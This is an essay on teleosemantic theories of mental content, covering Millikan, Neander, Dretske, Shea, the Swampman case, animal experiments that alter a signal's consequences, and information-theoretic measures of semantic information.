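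Ruth Millikan, who published the first book-length version of teleosemantics in 1984, begins with the mechanism that uses a signal. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates her approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. One call makes the monkeys that hear it run into the trees, which is a good way to escape a leopard. Another makes them look up, which helps if there is an eagle. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. Each call's truth condition is the circumstance in which the consumers' response is appropriate.

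Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. In the frog, the retina produces the signal, and the machinery that aims the tongue and swallows the catch consumes it. On Millikan's theory, the signal's meaning depends on what the world had to be like, on past occasions when this machinery did its job, for the signal to have helped in the usual way. There had to be food in front of the frog, because the darkness of an object doesn't nourish it, so the signal means something like "frog food there, now". When a frog snaps at an inedible pellet, its signal is false.

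Under this theory, a signal can keep its meaning even when it is usually wrong. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Even if nine slaps out of ten are false alarms, a slap still means danger, because diving has helped beavers only when danger was present. A theory based on how often the signal and the danger occur together would have trouble explaining this.

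Paul Pietroski's story of the kimus is a problem for Millikan's theory. One of these simple creatures is born with a mechanism that makes it approach red things, so every morning it climbs a hill towards the red sunrise. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, so this kimu survives and its descendants inherit the mechanism. The mechanism helped because there were no snorfs on the hill, so on Millikan's theory its signal seems to mean something like "no snorfs that way". But a kimu may never have met a snorf, and might not run away if it did. It seems far more natural to say that the kimu sees red and likes it. Millikan can insist on her answer, as she does in similar cases, but then the content of a perceptual state can be something the animal cannot perceive.

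### Success semantics

A related theory applies the same idea to beliefs. In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken's belief that a caterpillar is poisonous might consist in behaviour that is useful exactly when the caterpillar is poisonous. Later writers developed this into *success semantics*. In one formula:

B is the belief that C if and only if, for every desire D, an action that B and D together cause would satisfy D exactly when C is true.

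Suppose you want coffee and believe that the café is open, so you go there. You will get coffee only if it is open. You might also fail because you forgot your wallet, but that doesn't make the belief false. The phrase "for every desire" excludes having your wallet from what makes the belief true. If you went to meet a friend, you wouldn't need your wallet, but the café would still have to be open.

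The formula explains errors that correlation can't. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who puts on prism glasses that flip what she sees and then reaches left for things on her right. Her visual states still carry just as much information about where things are, but the mistake shows up only when she acts on them.

The formula still has to exclude conditions that every plan needs, such as that nobody has locked you in your house, because "the café is open" shouldn't mean that as well. It also needs an account of what satisfies a desire, which is again a question about content. J. T. Whyte suggested that a desire is for whatever makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour it caused. But a pill that removed hunger might then satisfy it as well as a meal. A more plausible answer is that hunger is a desire for food because it evolved to make animals eat,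 but this relies on biological function.

Success semantics favours "food" as the meaning of the frog's signal, at least if we allow the frog a desire to eat. But the frog uses the signal for little except eating. It lacks the variety of desires that let us distinguish the café being open from the wallet being forgotten, so we can't easily use the formula to decide between "food there" and "food there and no glass in the way".

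### Neander's producers

Karen Neander agreed with Millikan that content depends on selected functions, but she looked at the mechanism that produces the signal. On her view, a sensory state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of producing that state in response to C. Here "in response to" means "caused by". A toad's visual system can respond to an object's size, shape and movement, but its nutritional value has no effect on the retina. Neander therefore concluded that the toad's signal is about a small, dark, moving thing of a certain shape.

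The pellet fits that description, so a healthy frog that snaps at it has seen it correctly, even though it gets no food. For Neander, misrepresentation occurs when the visual system malfunctions, as when one of Ewert's brain-damaged toads hunts something that should have frightened it away.

Neander's theory must also explain why the signal isn't about the image on the retina, which causes it too. She answered that the system responds to the image in order to respond to the object, not the other way round. This is reasonable, but a defender of Millikan can likewise say that the system responds to small dark things in order to respond to food. Neander could reply that food as such isn't among the causes of the signal.

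Neander also argued that biologists use the contents she proposes when they explain how toads recognise prey. Ewert's explanation is about the shape and movement of strips, and "food" would contribute nothing to it. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) similarly judges theories of content by their scientific usefulness, and argues that Millikan's theory fails this test. Neander's content is the useful one for explaining how a toad's brain separates a worm from a twig, but an explanation of why an animal with this visual system stays alive also has to mention that the things it snaps at are usually prey. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, defends a version of teleosemantics that gives weight to both causes and behaviour.

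### Dretske and Shea

Fred Dretske thought that a state represents something when it has acquired a function because of what it indicates. A toad stung by a bee will often refuse bees afterwards. An inner state that already occurred when the toad saw bees now controls this refusal, and it gained that control because it indicated bees. From then on, its function is to indicate them. If the toad later refuses a harmless fly that looks like a bee, it has misrepresented the fly.

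We could still say that the state indicates yellow-and-black insects, and that the toad was right. Dretske replied that an animal that learns can pick up new signs of the same thing. If the toad also learns to recognise bees by their buzz, the state no longer corresponds to any one appearance. Its causes all have in common that they are signs of a bee.

The frog's response to specks is mostly inborn, and Dretske denied that inborn reflexes involve beliefs. Selection among the frog's ancestors wired the fibre to the tongue, so what the fibre indicates in this particular frog had no part in the wiring. The frog that snaps at a pellet therefore has no false belief. At most, its detector has failed to do what evolution selected it for, and Dretske's theory doesn't make clear whether that was to detect specks or food. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects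 that even learning can't give a state its first content, because learning already needs a system with the right causal organisation. This objection doesn't seem fatal, because a connection that doesn't yet represent anything can still grow stronger when it leads to food.

Nicholas Shea uses a wider notion of function. A *task function* is an outcome that a system produces robustly, from different starting points and in different conditions, and that some process has stabilised. That process could be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the individual's survival. An inner state gets its content from the correlation that directly explains how the system achieves such an outcome. In *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, Salay (2021) quotes Shea's summary that "correlations turn into content when they are exploited by a system", and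 gives Shea's example of a rat that reaches the same place in a maze by several routes.

A toad also gets its prey from many starting points, by turning, creeping forward and then snapping. Catching food is a plausible task function, and the signal's correlation with food at a certain place most directly explains the toad's success. The correlation with dark specks explains it only because the specks are usually food. On this reading, a signal triggered by the pellet is an error, as it is for Millikan. But Shea doesn't need to find a consumer in the toad's brain to reach this verdict, and he thinks neuroscience offers no principled way to find one.

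Salay doubts that such explanations show there is any content inside the animal. She points out that Shea compares them with a sequence of local causes rather than with other large-scale explanations, such as equations that describe an animal and its surroundings as one changing system. Her complaint about the comparison is fair, but the equations would also have to include where the food is, so they don't help an internalist.

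### Swampman

All these theories depend on the past, and the usual objection to them is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges its molecules into an exact duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. It has no ancestors and hasn't learned anything, so a theory that requires a history of selection or learning implies that none of its states has any content. Most people find this hard to believe when they imagine Swampman putting up an umbrella in the rain. Davidson also thought that his duplicate would have no thoughts, but his reasons were not about evolution.

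Millikan accepts the conclusion. She thinks biological kinds are historical, so a duplicate heart that formed in a swamp wouldn't be a heart. David Papineau has replied that teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and that an imaginary creature can't refute it. This is a good answer if the objection rests only on our intuitions about Swampman, but it doesn't address the worry that his behaviour seems to have the same explanation as Davidson's. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, discusses whether teleosemantics mistakes an account of how a mechanism evolved for an account of how it works now.

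Shea replies that Swampman has no settled content at first but will soon acquire some. Landau and Keren (2026), who are interested in language models without any evolutionary past, explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that on his view content can appear once the new creature gets feedback from its surroundings and its successes become stable. If the lightning had made a frog instead, its first snap at a fly would be a lucky accident. After a week of eating flies, the frog would be alive because it snaps at them, and a snap at a pellet could then count as a mistake. It is strange that the frog's signals should gain a meaning during the week even if its retina and brain haven't changed, but less strange than saying that they could never have one.

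On some accounts, a part's function doesn't depend on its history. According to John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, a part's function is the effect by which it tends to help the creature survive in its natural habitat. Other philosophers hold that a part has a function if it helps maintain the organism that maintains it. A heart does this by pumping blood, some of which feeds the heart. On either account, the swamp frog's snapping could have a function as soon as there are flies around.

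These accounts give Swampman content sooner, but that content still depends on his surroundings, so it isn't narrow. What helps the swamp frog survive depends on whether the specks around it are flies or pellets, and a creature just made by lightning has no natural habitat to determine which of these counts. An internalist who dislikes what teleosemantics implies about Swampman would need an account of content that relies on neither history nor surroundings.

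In the online discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant proposes that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can predict them well by treating them as optimised to match the world, just as we predict a grandmaster's moves by assuming she wants to win. Another replies that this is no longer teleosemantics, because no optimisation has taken place. The second participant is right about the label, since the proposal is closer to Dennett's view than to Millikan's.

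### A defect in the theories or a fact about frogs?

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's detector means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If nearly all the specks in a frog's surroundings are flies, a frog that snaps at specks and a frog that snaps at flies will eat the same meals and leave the same number of descendants.

Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* partly answers the question of what the frog's detector signal means. If a toy sieve lets only the smallest balls through, and all the smallest balls are green, the sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. A small red ball would also get through, and a large green one would not. Similarly, frogs caught flies, but catching flies helped them because flies are food. Nutritious beetles would have helped them just as well. This is a reason to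 reject "fly" as the signal's meaning.

The history of selection doesn't settle whether the frog's signal means "food" or "small dark moving thing". Neander explained why with an example about antelopes. A mutation changes the structure of their haemoglobin, which lets their blood take up more oxygen, which lets them live on higher ground. Selection favoured the mutation for all three effects, because each helped by causing the next. In the frog, the signal responds to a speck, the tongue hits it and food reaches the stomach. The fly had to be small, dark and moving to trigger the snap, and it had to be food to nourish the frog. These steps form a single causal chain, and nothing else in the history of selection determines which of them the signal is about.

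Philosophers disagree about how to respond to this indeterminacy. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks earlier theories can't solve the problem and proposes an explanation-based version of teleosemantics that he thinks can. Bergman (2021) argues that the indeterminacy is real. Millikan's *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024) returns to the case after four decades and rejects the common assumption that teleosemantics is plausible only if it gives one definite answer about the frog's optic nerve. She complains that the huge literature on the question has spread a crude picture of how her theory works.

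She has good reason to reject that assumption. Nothing the detector does or would do distinguishes food from small dark moving things, since a pellet and a fly of the same size produce the same signal and the same snap. The English phrases "food" and "small dark moving thing" differ because English speakers can ask whether a dark speck is edible. If the frog's visual system cannot make that distinction, it is a mistake to expect either phrase to translate its signal exactly. The remaining indeterminacy about this detector is therefore mainly a fact about frogs.

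This indeterminacy would become a defect if it were the same in every animal. A theory would be wrong if it also left open whether your thought "that's food" was about food or about dark specks, because you can see a speck and wonder whether to eat it. The theories should therefore predict less indeterminacy in animals that can tell the candidates apart, and to some extent they do. A toad that learns from a sting to refuse an insect it would once have eaten has begun to separate how things look from whether they are good to eat. Dretske's account explains why this makes the toad's states more definite.

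If we accept that there is no fact about whether the signal means "food" or "small dark moving thing", we must also accept that there is no fact about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. But the frog has failed to get a meal whichever content we choose.

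## Animal experiments that alter a signal's consequences

Small dark moving things in the frog's surroundings have nearly always been food, so we can't determine from its evolutionary history whether its signal is about food or about small dark moving things. Experimenters can separate things that normally occur together by connecting an old trigger to a new response, or an old response to a new trigger, and watching what the animal does.

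### An odour receptor in the wrong neuron

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. The smell of diacetyl attracts it. According to *Making "Sense" of Ecology from a Genetic Perspective*, yeast and lactic acid bacteria produce diacetyl in nature, so the smell may lead worms to rotting fruit and the microbes on it. The worm detects diacetyl with a receptor protein, ODR-10, in a pair of sensory neurons called AWA. Another pair, AWB, detects the repellent 2-nonanone, and worms avoid it less if a laser has killed these neurons.

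In 1997, Emily Troemel, Bruce Kimmel and Cornelia Bargmann published an experiment testing whether the receptor or the neuron makes a smell attractive. It is also a chapter of Troemel's thesis, *Chemosensory receptors in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1999). They took mutant worms without a working ODR-10 and gave them a copy of the gene that only the AWB neurons would switch on. They put the worms in the middle of a square plate with diacetyl along one edge. An hour later they counted the worms in the third of the plate nearest the diacetyl, subtracted the number in the furthest third, and divided by the total. If 20 worms out of 100 ended up near the diacetyl and 60 far from it, the score is −0.4.

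The mutants showed no preference at low concentrations of diacetyl, but the worms with the receptor in AWB moved away from it. Eight separately created strains did this. When the researchers killed the AWB neurons in these worms, the avoidance disappeared. They also gave the new gene to normal worms, which then had the receptor in both pairs of neurons. AWA and AWB need different channel proteins to pass on the signal from ODR-10, so the researchers could block either route by removing one protein.

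| Where the worm has the receptor | Response to diacetyl |
|---|---|
| AWA only (normal worm) | approaches |
| neither | none |
| AWB only | moves away |
| both | little or none |
| both, with AWA's route blocked | moves away |
| both, with AWB's route blocked | approaches, but less than normal |

Damage to the worms' sense of smell from the extra gene is unlikely to explain the result in the fourth row, because blocking one route restored the response that belonged to the other, as the last two rows show. The worms also responded normally to most other smells. All the strains grew up in the same conditions, so the difference between them did not come from experience.

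Troemel and her co-authors point out that they tested only one receptor in one new type of neuron, and that a different receptor might make AWB produce attraction. *Altered Sensory Code Drives Juvenile-to-Adult Behavioral Maturation in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that adult worms without AWB are less attracted to diacetyl than normal adults. This is some evidence that AWB does more than trigger avoidance, though it doesn't contradict the reversal.

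### Bitter receptors in sweet cells

Ken Mueller and colleagues made a similar change in mice in 2005. Some cells on a mouse's tongue normally detect sweet substances, and others detect bitter ones. When the researchers put a receptor for a bitter substance into the sweet cells, the mice became "strongly attracted" to that substance, according to a passage quoted in *The sweet taste quality is linked to a cluster of taste fibers*. Mice with the same receptor in their bitter cells avoided it. *The neural processing of taste* describes a version with a compound that mice normally can't taste. Mice liked the compound if its receptor was in their sweet cells and avoided it if the receptor was in their bitter cells. Because the compound is normally tasteless to mice, its own properties can't explain the difference.

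If a mouse eagerly drinks a bitter substance, we can't tell from its drinking whether it tastes the substance as sweet or tastes it as bitter and likes it. In 2018, Li Wang and colleagues separated recognizing a taste from liking or disliking it by silencing part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear and reward. The mice no longer showed the usual liking for sweet and dislike of bitter, but they could still tell the two apart in a trained task. So a taste has consequences beyond approach and avoidance, and a theory of meaning based on consequences also has to count what the mouse could learn to do with it.

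### Turning fear into attraction

The worm and taste experiments compared animals that were built differently. *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram* (Redondo, Kim and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that changed the effect of one set of cells within the same animal. The researchers used male mice whose recently active neurons made a light-sensitive protein only while their food contained no doxycycline, an antibiotic. By leaving the drug out for a short time, they could label the cells that were active during one experience. For some mice, this was four electric shocks to the feet in a particular chamber, and for others it was two hours with a female. Blue light from an optical fibre could later make the labelled cells fire. These cells were in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps an animal recognise where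 it is, in some mice and in the amygdala in others.

Two days later, each mouse explored a box in which the light came on whenever it entered one end. Compared with control mice, mice whose cells had been labelled during the shocks avoided the lit end, and mice whose cells had been labelled during the meeting with a female preferred it. Both results held whether the labelled cells were in the dentate gyrus or the amygdala.

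The researchers then switched the labelled cells on during the opposite experience. The mice that had been shocked now met two females, and the mice that had met a female now received shocks. After another two days, the light's effect had reversed in mice with labelled cells in the dentate gyrus. The 16 that had avoided the light now favoured it more than controls did, and the 17 that had favoured it now avoided it. Light without the second experience did not cause the reversal, and mice with labelled cells in the amygdala showed no reversal in either direction. The change from reward to fear was only narrowly statistically significant (the reported figures give a probability of about 0.047), so it is less secure than the change from fear to reward.

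The reversal also appeared without light. Mice that had gone from fear to reward returned to the chamber where they had received the shocks, which they had not visited since. They froze less than they had at the end of the shocks, while control mice showed no such drop. Light makes cells fire in an unnatural way, so we might learn little about memory from an effect that appeared only under the light. In a separate group, stimulating the dentate gyrus after the switch reactivated fewer of the amygdala cells that had been active in the first experience. The route from the hippocampus to the amygdala had apparently changed.

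A 2026 review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, explains the difference between the two regions by treating the dentate gyrus as a flexible index. Its cells represent a place, and learning can link them to good or bad outcomes, whereas the amygdala has separate populations of cells for good and bad that cannot easily switch roles. The review does not settle whether dentate gyrus cells are really neutral between good and bad. Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams*, found that positive and negative memories involve partly separate cells in another part of the hippocampus. In *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear*, reactivating positive or neutral memories reduced fear in mice more than reactivating negative ones.

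If the labelled cells do represent the chamber, they seem to have been about the same chamber throughout, even though the experiment reversed the behaviour they caused. Someone who identifies a state's meaning with everything it leads to would have to say that the meaning changed, which is the problem of holism again. A defender of this view could reply that only some of the consequences changed. For example, the cells might still help the mouse tell this chamber from others, but the experiment did not test that.

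### Rotated eyes and rewired ferrets

In the 1940s Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees. When he held food above one of these animals, it lunged downwards, and it never learned to correct the mistake. In some animals he also cut the optic nerve, and the fibres grew back to their old destinations in the brain. Each part of the retina still caused the same movement as before the operation, although it now received light from the opposite direction. The signal kept its effect on behaviour after its source had changed, as in the worm with a receptor in AWB.

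*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes an operation that researchers developed in newborn hamsters and ferrets. The researchers damage one of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which relays visual signals to the auditory cortex.

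In a study reported in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur rewired one hemisphere of the brain in a group of ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During training, the light appeared only where the normal hemisphere could detect it. The researchers then showed the light to the rewired hemisphere. The ferrets went to the light spout, although they should have gone to the sound spout if activity in the auditory cortex always meant sound to them. *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts that the ferrets still responded correctly after the researchers destroyed the visual relay in the thalamus, but not after they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

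That article denies that the auditory cortex had acquired a new capacity to represent things. It argues that the cortex was doing the same general job of detecting signals, with a new input, and that detecting a light doesn't require the sensitivity to edges and their orientation that other researchers had found in rewired cortex. This caution is reasonable, but the ferrets could do a little more than detect a light. Von Melchner and her colleagues also found that the ferrets could use the rewired pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

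In the ferrets, the signal's consequences changed along with its source. Activity in the auditory cortex now sent the animal to the light spout, which it would not have done in a normal ferret. The new input arrived early enough to change how the rest of the brain used the signal. The ferret results are therefore compatible with the view that consequences determine a signal's meaning, as they seemed to in the newts. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë, who discussed such cases in 2003, say that a region of cortex "defers" when it takes on the role of its new input and "dominates" when it keeps its old one. Their distinction helps describe how flexible a brain is, but it doesn't settle whether a signal's source or its use gives it meaning, because both change together in a region that defers.

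### Readers and codes

The neurons that receive signals from AWB respond to its firing, regardless of which receptor triggered it. If diacetyl and 2-nonanone produce the same pattern of firing in AWB, those neurons receive the same signal from it in both cases. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki made a general form of this point in 2010, arguing that a group of neurons firing together counts as a unit only relative to a *reader*, a downstream mechanism that responds to their joint firing.

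Suppose a reader neuron fires if at least 20 of its inputs arrive within 20 milliseconds. Twenty spikes in that interval count as one event for this reader, but the same spikes spread over 200 milliseconds don't make it fire. A second reader that adds up its inputs over a whole second would respond the same way to both patterns. We therefore can't tell how many units a recording contains just by looking for patterns in it, because a computer may find patterns that nothing in the brain responds to.

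Buzsáki's readers are a kind of consumer, and his principle applies the equivalence test to one part of a brain. A reader can be a single neuron or a muscle, so the principle doesn't require a little person inside the head who understands the signals. But it only separates one unit from another, without settling what any of them is about. The units also depend on where we draw a reader's boundaries, which are easy to draw for a muscle but hard for a region of cortex with connections in both directions.

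Romain Brette goes further in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019) and rejects much of the usual talk about neural codes. He argues that when neuroscientists say a neuron encodes a property, they usually mean that its firing varied with that property in an experiment. A neuron's firing rate may vary with the direction of a sound while the experimenter keeps the loudness fixed. Outside the laboratory it varies with loudness too, so the brain can't determine the sound's direction from the rate alone. Brette also argues that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. Researchers can say that the firing of AWB "encodes" diacetyl in the altered worms because they know which gene they inserted, but the worm doesn't know this.

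Brette's third complaint is that a chain from stimulus to code to response gets the causes wrong. Neurons receive individual spikes at particular times, not firing rates averaged over many trials, and those spikes lead to actions that change what the animal senses next.

In one reply to Brette, David Barack and Andrew Jaegle argued that he had misdescribed the causal claims scientists make when they analyse codes, and that dividing a complicated system into parts with their own jobs is a legitimate way to study it. The objection about loudness is stronger against single neurons than against groups, because a reader that combined several neurons with different sensitivities could often separate direction from loudness. Baker and colleagues suggest distinguishing between a state that carries information, one that carries it in a usable format, and one that the system actually uses. For example,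 the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object an animal is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple reader could use that information. This answer to Brette concedes part of his point, because a correlation in a recording establishes that a state carries information but not that the system uses it.

### How the rival theories read the results

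The altered worm is like the device whose light sensor we replaced with a temperature sensor, because it works much as it did before from the AWB neuron inwards. An internalist who identifies content with conceptual role can therefore say that the firing of AWB has the same narrow content in normal and altered worms, something like the instruction "go the other way". But the hippocampal cells' connections inside the mouse did change, so their narrow content could change too. The same is true of the ferret's auditory cortex. This account fits all the experiments, but as with the device, it doesn't explain why we want to say that a worm fleeing from the smell of its food has made a mistake.

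Teleosemantics explains the mistake easily. On Millikan's theory, the firing of AWB means something like "harmful stuff there", because turning away helped the worm's ancestors when something harmful was present. Diacetyl now sets off a false alarm. Neander would describe the content in terms of the repellents that AWB evolved to respond to, but she could agree that something has gone wrong. Similarly, a frog with rotated eyes misrepresents where the fly is. The mouse that freezes less in the chamber where it received shocks is harder to classify. Its cells acquired their new effect through learning, and on Dretske's theory learning can create new functions. But the cells were active around the females only because an experimenter had turned on a light. No female was ever in that chamber, so there is a good case that the mouse is wrong about it.

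Two worms, like the frogs from the two ponds, could be internal duplicates with different evolutionary histories. Millikan would allow their signals to differ in content, but an internalist would not. No experiment on the two worms could settle the disagreement, because they would behave the same way in every test.

Control of behaviour is also limited as evidence about content. Cutting off the oxygen to a mouse's brain changes its behaviour, but the level of oxygen in its blood needn't represent anything. Even when we are sure that a state has content, its control of behaviour is compatible with several contents. AWB would make the worm turn away whether its firing meant "2-nonanone", "danger" or "leave". Two states can also have the same content but lead to different behaviour, as when a hungry mouse and a well-fed one see the same piece of cheese. Researchers who change the inner states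 of language models face the same difficulty. Interventions are better evidence than correlations because they show that the system uses a state, but we need something more to say what the state is about.

### Saying what an animal distinguishes

Every candidate for the worm's content so far has been an English word or phrase. In 1979, Stephen Stich doubted that such words could specify even what a dog believes. When Fido digs for a bone in the garden, we say he believes there is a bone there, but he doesn't know that bones come from skeletons, and a convincing fake might satisfy him. If he lacks nearly all the beliefs that connect "bone" with other things for us, it seems wrong to say he has our concept of a bone. Replacing "bone" with "chewable thing" doesn't help, since he doesn't have our concept of a thing or of chewing either.

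One answer, which David Armstrong had already suggested, is that we use our words to pick out the object of Fido's belief without implying that he thinks of it as we do. This is a good answer if we only want to report what his belief is about, but it doesn't tell us how he thinks of the bone, which is what Stich said we couldn't state.

Jacob Beck, in *Why we can't say what animals think* (2013), accepts that animals have states with definite contents and asks why we find it so hard to express them. He thinks animals' states often have a different format from sentences. This explains the difficulty better than a lack of words, since we could invent new ones. For example, how well many animals compare two quantities depends on the ratio between them. A pigeon that can tell 10 pecks from 20 will be about as good at telling 20 from 40, but it may be unable to tell 19 from 20. "Twenty" is therefore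 too precise a word for its state. "About twenty" doesn't fit either, because it uses the exact number and adds a concept of approximation that the pigeon probably lacks.

Sentences also have parts that we can freely recombine. Anyone who understands "10 is less than 19" and "11 is less than 20" can also understand "10 is less than 20" and "19 is less than 20". The pigeon may manage the first three comparisons and not the last. If so, its states don't combine the way sentences do, and translating them into a sentence adds structure they lack. McCarthy made a similar point about describing a thermostat with "The room is too cold".

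Beck's explanation allows other ways of describing what the pigeon distinguishes. A graph could show how often the pigeon confuses each pair of quantities more exactly than any number word could. But when pigeons peck at a steady rate, 20 pecks also take twice as long as 10. Unless the experimenter varies the rate, the graph would look the same whether the pigeon was tracking the number of pecks or the time they took.

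## Two mathematical measures of meaning for the system itself

A graph of a pigeon's confusions shows what the pigeon can tell apart, but not whether any of those differences matter to it. The thermostat raised the same problem. Two groups of scientists have tried to solve it mathematically, so that nobody outside the system has to say what its states mean. One group measures how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it keep existing. The other starts from consciousness and considers only how the parts of a system affect one another.

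### Correlation and survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, begin with *mutual information*, the standard measure of how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. If x is a state of the system and y a state of its environment, the mutual information in bits is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))],

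where the sum runs over all pairs of states. Suppose a bird has hidden its seeds in one of two trees, each equally likely. If its memory always matches the right tree, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the memory is right four times in five, it is only 0.28 bits, and if the memory is right half the time, it is zero.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the forest carries as much information about the bird as the bird does about the forest. Mutual information also includes correlations that make no difference to the bird. For example, the bird's feathers might carry a thousand bits about last summer's weather that do not affect whether the bird survives the winter.

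Kolchinsky and Wolpert add a *viability function* to pick out the correlations that matter. It measures how far the system still exists at some later time. They use negative entropy, V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is highest when the system is certain to be in one particular state. Living things occupy a tiny fraction of the states their atoms could be in. According to one estimate, the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million, so a bacterium with high entropy is almost certainly dead. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that the same system has survived. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person could turn into a rhinoceros without losing viability on this measure.

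The last ingredient is an intervention that scrambles the correlation between system and environment but changes nothing else. For the birds, this means placing each in a forest chosen at random, so that its memory no longer matches where the seeds are. The *value of information* is the system's later viability without the scrambling minus its later viability with it. After a year, more of the scrambled birds than the unscrambled ones will have starved, so the birds' information had a high value. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster than before, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea continues much as it would have. A frozen puddle moved to a mild night thaws, but it is just as likely to remain a puddle. This gives us a reason to exclude the puddle, which the equivalence test didn't provide.

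Scrambling everything shows that some of the information matters, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore consider partial scramblings, which lump some states of the environment together so that the system can't tell them apart. They define the *semantic information* as the smallest amount of mutual information that a partial scrambling can leave without changing viability at all, and they count the rest as meaningless to that system.

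### A forager with five places to look

Their worked example is an agent in the middle of a row of five sites. The food is at one of these sites, with equal probability for each. The agent has stored the correct site as its target and walks towards it. It eats as soon as it is within one site of the food, and dies if it goes five steps without eating. Its initial mutual information with the environment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

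Food at site 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so the agent doesn't need to know which of these sites has it. The best partial scrambling keeps only three possibilities apart:

| Where the food is | Probability p | log₂(1/p) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| site 1 | 1/5 | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| site 2, 3 or 4 | 3/5 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| site 5 | 1/5 | 2.32 | 0.46 |

The contributions come to 1.37 bits before rounding, so about 59 per cent of the agent's information is semantic.

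We can also roughly estimate how much this information is worth. An agent with a random target misses the food only if the food is at an end site (probability 2/5) and its target isn't on that side (probability 3/5), so about 24 per cent of the scrambled agents starve. In this model a dead agent has an internal entropy of 100 bits, so these deaths should reduce viability by somewhat more than 20 bits. The full model, which also lets food rot, gives 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits of viability for each bit of information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert make the same comparison in units of energy. Acquiring a bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If that bit reveals which of two places has a hamburger containing a million joules, and there is time to visit only one, it is worth half a million joules on average.

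They define the *semantic content* of a state as the probabilities of the environment's states given that state, after the best partial scrambling. Stored targets of site 2 and site 4 therefore have the same content, because under both the food is equally likely to be at site 2, 3 or 4. But the agent walks left with one target and right with the other, so the equivalence test treats the two states as different. Semantic information counts only consequences that affect survival, so it can merge states that lead to different behaviour.

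This kind of content can be indeterminate too. Suppose a bird remembers two stores of seeds but has time to reach only one before nightfall. Either memory alone would keep it alive, so two different partial scramblings are equally good, and the bird's states have different contents under each. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept this result and say the bird has redundant sources of semantic information. That seems reasonable for measuring how much of the information matters, but less so for determining what a particular memory is about.

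### How accurate a sensor needs to be

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a forager that burns fuel as it moves around a square field at constant speed. The forager detects food within a distance R, turns towards it, and collects it once it is within a smaller distance r. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime. The researchers added noise to the sensor instead of scrambling a memory, so that the forager's heading was wrong by a random angle of up to 180° × η. The sensor then supplies log₂(1/η) bits each time it detects food.

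A forager heading for food at distance R with an error of θ passes within R sin θ of it, and can collect it if this is no more than r. The largest amount of noise at which the forager never misses is therefore η = (1/π) arcsin(r/R). If R is twice r, this comes to 1/6:

| Noise η | Largest error | Bits per detection | Result when R = 2r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 11° | 4 | always reaches the food |
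| 1/6 | 30° | 2.58 | only just reaches food at distance R |
| 1/2 | 90° | 1 | often misses |
| 1 | 180° | 0 | sets off in a random direction |

Sowinski and colleagues simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels. Expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached the predicted value, which they call the semantic threshold, and then fell steeply. The benefit of an extra bit was greatest near the threshold. The threshold depended only on r and R, not on the forager's speed or metabolism. It stayed the same when foragers wandered at random or used other search patterns.

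Their result doesn't quite fit the original definition, which requires viability to stay exactly the same. Even slight noise makes the forager take a slightly longer route, which shortens its life a little. Under that definition, every bit would be semantic, even from an infinitely precise sensor. When R is twice r, their formula for the lowest possible viability gives about 93 per cent of the maximum at the threshold. Ignoring so small a loss is sensible, but someone has to decide how large a loss can be ignored, just as someone has to choose how finely to describe an animal's behaviour.

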